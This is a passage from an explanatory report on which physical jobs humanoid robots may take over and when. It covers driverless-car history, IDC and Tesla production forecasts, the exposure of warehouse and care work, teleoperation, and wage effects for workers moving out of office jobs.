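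Driving also gives some idea of how long it can take to turn a demonstration into a service. Five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race in 2005, and Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By 2025 its fleet had reached about 3,000 cars. Driving should have been easier to automate than housework, because millions of people were already recording it and a car has to avoid objects rather than handle them. But engineers in 2005 did not have today's learning methods, so it isn't safe to assume that humanoid robots will also need fifteen years, or that they will need much less.

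### Which physical jobs robots reach first

In 2026 robots are displacing very few of the people who do physical jobs outside factories. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) reports that IDC had just raised its forecast for 2030 by about 50%, to more than 750,000 humanoid robots shipped that year. If all of them went to the United States and did full-time jobs there, they would replace about 0.5% of American workers in a year, the average pace at which farming shrank in the twentieth century. But most will go to other countries, many will go to laboratories and homes, and few will do as much work as a person. Robots are therefore unlikely to close off physical work across the American economy before 2030, though they could close off particular jobs.

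Whether robots close off physical work after 2030 depends heavily on whether they become useful. At full capacity, Tesla's Fremont line could make more robots in a year than IDC expects the whole industry to ship in 2030, and Tesla eventually wants to build 10 million a year in Texas. If each of those 10 million could do one person's job, a year's output would equal one in every 16 American workers. No earlier machine took over jobs at close to that rate. Nobody has yet shown that a robot able to do so many jobs can be built, and Musk has missed his target dates before, but the car industry shows that factories could produce machines in such numbers.

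Jobs are most exposed to robots when the surroundings are controlled, the objects are similar and mistakes do little harm. Moving boxes in a warehouse, loading parts into a machine and sorting parcels meet all three conditions. Driving on a mapped road meets the first two, but mistakes there can kill. These jobs also run around the clock, which spreads the price of a robot over more hours. About 7 million Americans work as hand labourers and material movers, and robots will probably start doing parts of their work before that of any other large group of physical workers outside factories.

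Electrical work and plumbing are hard for robots. Every old house is different, the fault is behind a wall, and a bad repair can start a fire, so the law often requires a licensed person. Care is harder still. More than 4 million Americans help older and disabled people at home, where they may lift someone who is frail and frightened out of a bath. A robot that drops one patient in 50,000 would probably be banned, whereas dropping one tote in 50 is a nuisance. The small household humanoids now on sale in China are companions and teaching toys for children and do none of this work.

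Robots can affect workers by doing only part of their job. A hospital that uses machines to deliver linen and medicines may hire fewer porters, and portering is one of the few hospital jobs open to people without qualifications. Remotely controlled robots can also move part of a physical job abroad, as telephone lines did with call-centre work, long before they can do the job alone. In Tokyo, for example, robots from the company Telexistence restock convenience store shelves, and workers in Manila take over when one fails.

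Even without robots, wages in care and the trades could fall if many displaced office workers moved there. AI could lower them further by coaching beginners through repairs that once took years to learn, so that more people could do the work. But an ageing population should keep demand for care growing, so care workers have better prospects than warehouse workers for both jobs and wages.

Warehouse work and driving take the least training, and they are also the physical jobs that robots are closest to doing. Nursing and the skilled trades look safe for much longer but take years to enter. An office clerk with savings and two years to spare can train as a nurse with little reason to fear being replaced by a robot, but a clerk who needs a wage next month is more likely to take a job that robots may soon do.
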